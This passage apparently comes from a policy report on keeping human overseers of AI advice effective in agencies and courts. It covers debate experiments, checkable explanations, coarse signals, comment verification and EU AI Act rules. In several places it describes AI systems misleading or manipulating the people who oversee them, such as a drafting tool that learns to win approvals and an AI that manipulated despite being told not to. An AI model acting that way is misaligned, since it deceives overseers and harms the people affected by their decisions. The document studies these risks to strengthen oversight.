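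The main drawback of deciding a case before reading the tool's draft is the time it takes. Suppose a Nevada referee needs three hours to decide a case alone and 20 minutes to review a draft. A hundred cases take 300 hours without the tool and about 33 with it. If the referee decides every case before reading the draft, the total is about 333 hours, so the tool saves no time. If the referee does this for a random ten of the hundred, the total is about 63 hours. The referee would also get some practice at deciding cases unaided, which might slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

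### Explanations that are quick to check

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing, even though they seem an obvious remedy for blind trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. An overseer may treat a fluent explanation as evidence of competence without checking any of the claims it adds.

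Explanations help more when they make checking easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's route easy to check, people followed fewer wrong routes. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, much as recruiters do in Dell'Acqua's model. On this account, people have no reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as long as solving the problem themselves.

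A drafting tool can make its claims easier to check by linking each statement to the line of the hearing transcript that supports it. If a link cuts the time needed to check a claim from two minutes to 20 seconds, a referee can check 37 claims in about 12 minutes instead of 74. The links would make an invented quotation easy to catch, but not a missing document, since the draft would have no link to it. Mazes are also unusually easy to check, whereas a referee who opens the right page of a transcript may still have to decide whether the witness was telling the truth.

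### Telling the overseer less

An AI can also give the overseer a simpler signal, without an argument that could sway them. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. They paid a small bonus for each correct decision. Some participants had no AI, some saw the AI's full score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold.

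The most effective signal told participants only whether the score was above 50%. Those who saw it were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the full score and 6 points more often than those without AI. They were also about 7% faster than those who saw the full score. Thresholds of 30% and 70% led to less accurate decisions than the 50% threshold, so the simpler format wasn't enough by itself.

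People can decide better with less information. Suppose the AI gives 100 applicants a 60% chance of repaying on time. Approving them all would be right about 60 times, and denying them all about 40 times. A loan officer who sees the 60% figure but distrusts the AI might deny many of them. If the AI reports only that their chances are above 50%, the officer can't distinguish them from much stronger applicants and is more likely to approve them.

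A yes-or-no signal that makes people follow an AI more often helps only if the AI's advice is worth following. In this experiment, the AI was honest, and the specialists' own reading of an application added no useful information to its score. If the AI were misleading, the signal would do harm. A yes-or-no signal prevents the AI from overwhelming an official with claims, but it also removes details that might reveal an error. It is better suited to routine predictions that the agency can check against later outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, than to contested cases.

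Dreyfuss and Hoong also found that specialists with less experience gained more from AI help, and that men gained nearly four times as much as women, apparently because men were more willing to rely on it. Their statistical model predicts that choosing a threshold for each specialist would add another 2.5 points of accuracy. This tailoring would be meant to help specialists decide, but the agency would have to keep a record of how each employee responds to advice, and a misleading adviser could use that record too.

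### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

Debate gives an overseer two advisers who argue for opposite answers. Each has a reason to point out facts the other leaves out, so debate helps when an adviser misleads by presenting only the true facts that favor its answer. A warden or a linked explanation may miss this. Debate depends on the honest adviser being able to show the overseer why the other is wrong.

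In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about stories they couldn't read. Two AI debaters who had the text argued for different answers, and the judges could see which of their quotations were genuine. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. They also did better with a debate than with a single adviser who was as likely to argue for the wrong answer as the right one. This second comparison is better because part of the gain over having no help must come from learning anything about the story.

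Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of reading task with human experts as debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% with a single adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate had no clear advantage. GPT-4 was a weak debater compared with later models, so this result may mean only that debate needs debaters who can find each other's mistakes.

Public controversies are a harder test because judges already have opinions about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared a debate between two opposing AI advisers with advice from a single one, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved human judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the subject. On COVID-19, people with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics, so prior opinion limited how much debate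 could help.

In an earlier experiment, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave readers short arguments for two possible answers to hard reading questions, but the arguments didn't make the readers more accurate. Other people had written the arguments, and neither side could reply to the other. The format may explain the result, but an agency that showed an overseer only a paragraph for each side before asking for approval would be using much the same format.

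Debate also gives the overseer two sets of claims to check. If a tool's drafts are right 90% of the time, an adviser who argues against them will usually be defending the wrong ruling. A referee who judged debates as accurately as Khan's participants would be right 88% of the time, slightly less often than one who signed every draft. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the example suggests reserving debate for disputed or important cases.

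### Limits on what people can submit

A regulator can apply all these methods and still have too much to read. Wagner blames this on rules that reward excessive submissions, and proposes limiting the length of each party's filings, as appeal courts do. Parties would also have to verify their data and support important factual claims with analysis. The parties, who know the material best, would then have to decide what matters.

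Wagner quotes a trade association whose comments to the EPA filled about a foot and a half of shelf. When it appealed, the court's rules forced it to cut the material to 100 pages. The association later conceded that on many of the dropped points "we were just whining". This anecdote shows that a party can write much less when it has to, but not that regulators make better rules as a result.

Page limits work better against one company's very long submission than against a flood of short emails. The 20,000 messages about gas heaters could all have met a one-page limit. A company can also get around a limit on the number of contacts by working through subsidiaries and trade associations, so Wagner proposes that agencies record every contact instead. A strict page limit could hurt a small group that needs 60 pages to explain one technical fault. The agency could allow extra pages for evidence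 that other parties haven't submitted, but someone would have to decide which evidence qualifies.

Wagner thinks a free-speech challenge to reasonable page limits is unlikely to succeed, since courts accept similar restrictions on legal briefs. But the limits could be unfair to people who can't afford help condensing their case. Wagner also proposes expanding participation. Agencies could subsidise groups that comment on obscure technical rules, or offer prizes for the best comments in the public interest. These measures would cost money and give staff more to read, but they may bring back opponents whose criticism helps staff see which points are trivial.

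### Checking who wrote a comment

When the air quality district in Los Angeles asked people whether they had sent the emails in their names, few answered. Checking identities before accepting comments, for example by sending a confirmation link to the address given, should work better. But a campaign that controls thousands of email accounts could click the links itself, and stricter identity checks would discourage some real people from commenting.

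Suppose 5,000 of 20,000 comments are filed under the names of people who never wrote them. A check on senders stops 90% of these but also leads 20% of the genuine senders to give up. The agency then receives 500 false comments and 12,000 genuine ones, so the share of false comments falls from 25% to 4%. It also loses 3,000 genuine comments, some of which may be from workers who fear their employer, immigrants who don't want to give the government their details, and people who find online forms difficult.

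The agency should check whether a real person chose to send the comment, not whether AI helped write it. A resident who describes a problem to a chatbot and sends the letter it drafts participates as much as one who signs a campaign's printed card. Rejecting text that looks machine-written would penalise residents who need help writing and would not stop false comments written by people.

### Sampling and independent summaries

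A random sample of comments easily misses rare technical points. An agency could therefore use a sample only to count opinions, and ask for technical evidence on a separate form that staff would read in full. If staff sampled 400 of 20,000 comments, nobody would read what the other 19,600 people wrote. US agencies must also legally consider all the comments on a proposed rule, so they may be able to use a sample only to plan their reading.

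Summaries cover everyone's comments, but they give whoever writes them control over what officials see. An agency can reduce this risk by using two summarisers that come from different suppliers and don't see each other's work, because they are less likely to leave out the same points. The agency could also show each organisation the summary of its submission and let it correct mistakes. Checking the summary takes little effort because the organisation already knows what it wrote, though it can also use the chance to argue its case again.

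Wagner also suggests appointing an independent advocate to comment on a rule on behalf of groups that haven't taken part, or having an independent expert panel advise on it. Such advice needn't bind the agency. In 2006 the EPA rejected a recommendation on soot limits that 20 of the 22 members of its scientific committee supported, but the public record let outsiders see the disagreement and criticise the decision.

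Another of Wagner's proposals resembles deciding before seeing the advice. A small team inside the agency would draft a rule without any contact with companies, campaigners or political appointees. The agency could later change the draft but would have to explain any major changes. The team might overlook practical problems that only the companies know about, so Wagner would let it ask for specific information. None of these institutional reforms comes with a controlled test showing that it improves decisions.

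### What EU law says about manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. According to a think tank post, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

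Manipulation does not have to be intended, since the effect is enough, and the harm can fall on someone other than the person misled. Both points apply to oversight. A tool that learned to win approvals might mislead a referee without anyone planning it, and the claimant would suffer.

But the ban has a high threshold and doesn't cover most of the influence that overseers face. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission's guidelines exclude an emotional appeal if the system is open about it and gives accurate information. They also exclude false statements that a generative AI system makes by mistake, if its developer has warned users that this can happen. An error like Copilot's invented football match would therefore probably be lawful. Neither a long report nor a good record that makes officials stop checking is a manipulative technique.

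About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under the Act's list of prohibited practices. That could mean companies were complying, authorities weren't ready, or cases are hard to prove.

### What EU law says about human oversight

In the European Commission's current official text of the EU AI Act, *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

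These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In July 2026 the European Union adopted a law that postponed them. The table gives the current dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Oversight of high-risk uses, such as deciding on benefits or asylum | 2 December 2027 |
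| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A public agency that starts using a high-risk tool before the oversight rules apply may have until August 2030 to comply, unless the tool's design changes significantly. Other organisations' older systems are exempt from the high-risk rules altogether unless their design changes significantly.

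Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. Wrong matches can do the most harm in this kind of work, as the false arrest in Detroit showed.

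Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since the bias can persist even in people who know they should verify the output. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an agency could give its staff good training, a clear screen and a stop button without finding out whether they notice a faulty draft. Testing staff with planted errors would show whether the agency had met the law's aim, in line with Green's proposal for evidence before adoption.

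### What AI companies' own rules say

AI companies set rules for how their models should treat users, and have separate frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management of this kind is still voluntary. The three companies below have treated manipulation differently.

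- **OpenAI** publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including through psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.
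- **Anthropic** published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It tells them to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It treats influence that the model wouldn't want to disclose as a warning sign. The company's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion, on the grounds that researchers didn't yet understand the risk well enough.
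- **Google DeepMind** added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result. Google also bans users of its AI from running scams and from spreading some kinds of misleading claims about government.

Written rules don't guarantee that an AI will behave as told. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, an AI told not to deceive anyone still used some manipulative tactics, and it influenced people's opinions on policy about as much as an AI told to manipulate. A model could therefore mostly follow a ban on manipulation and still sway the people who use it.

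The frameworks also cover a different danger from the one most overseers face. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns severe, large-scale harm. A tool that led referees to sign one faulty draft in five might never meet that threshold, and a developer that tested only the model's conversations wouldn't learn about the faulty rulings. The agency would have to measure those itself, with its own staff and cases.
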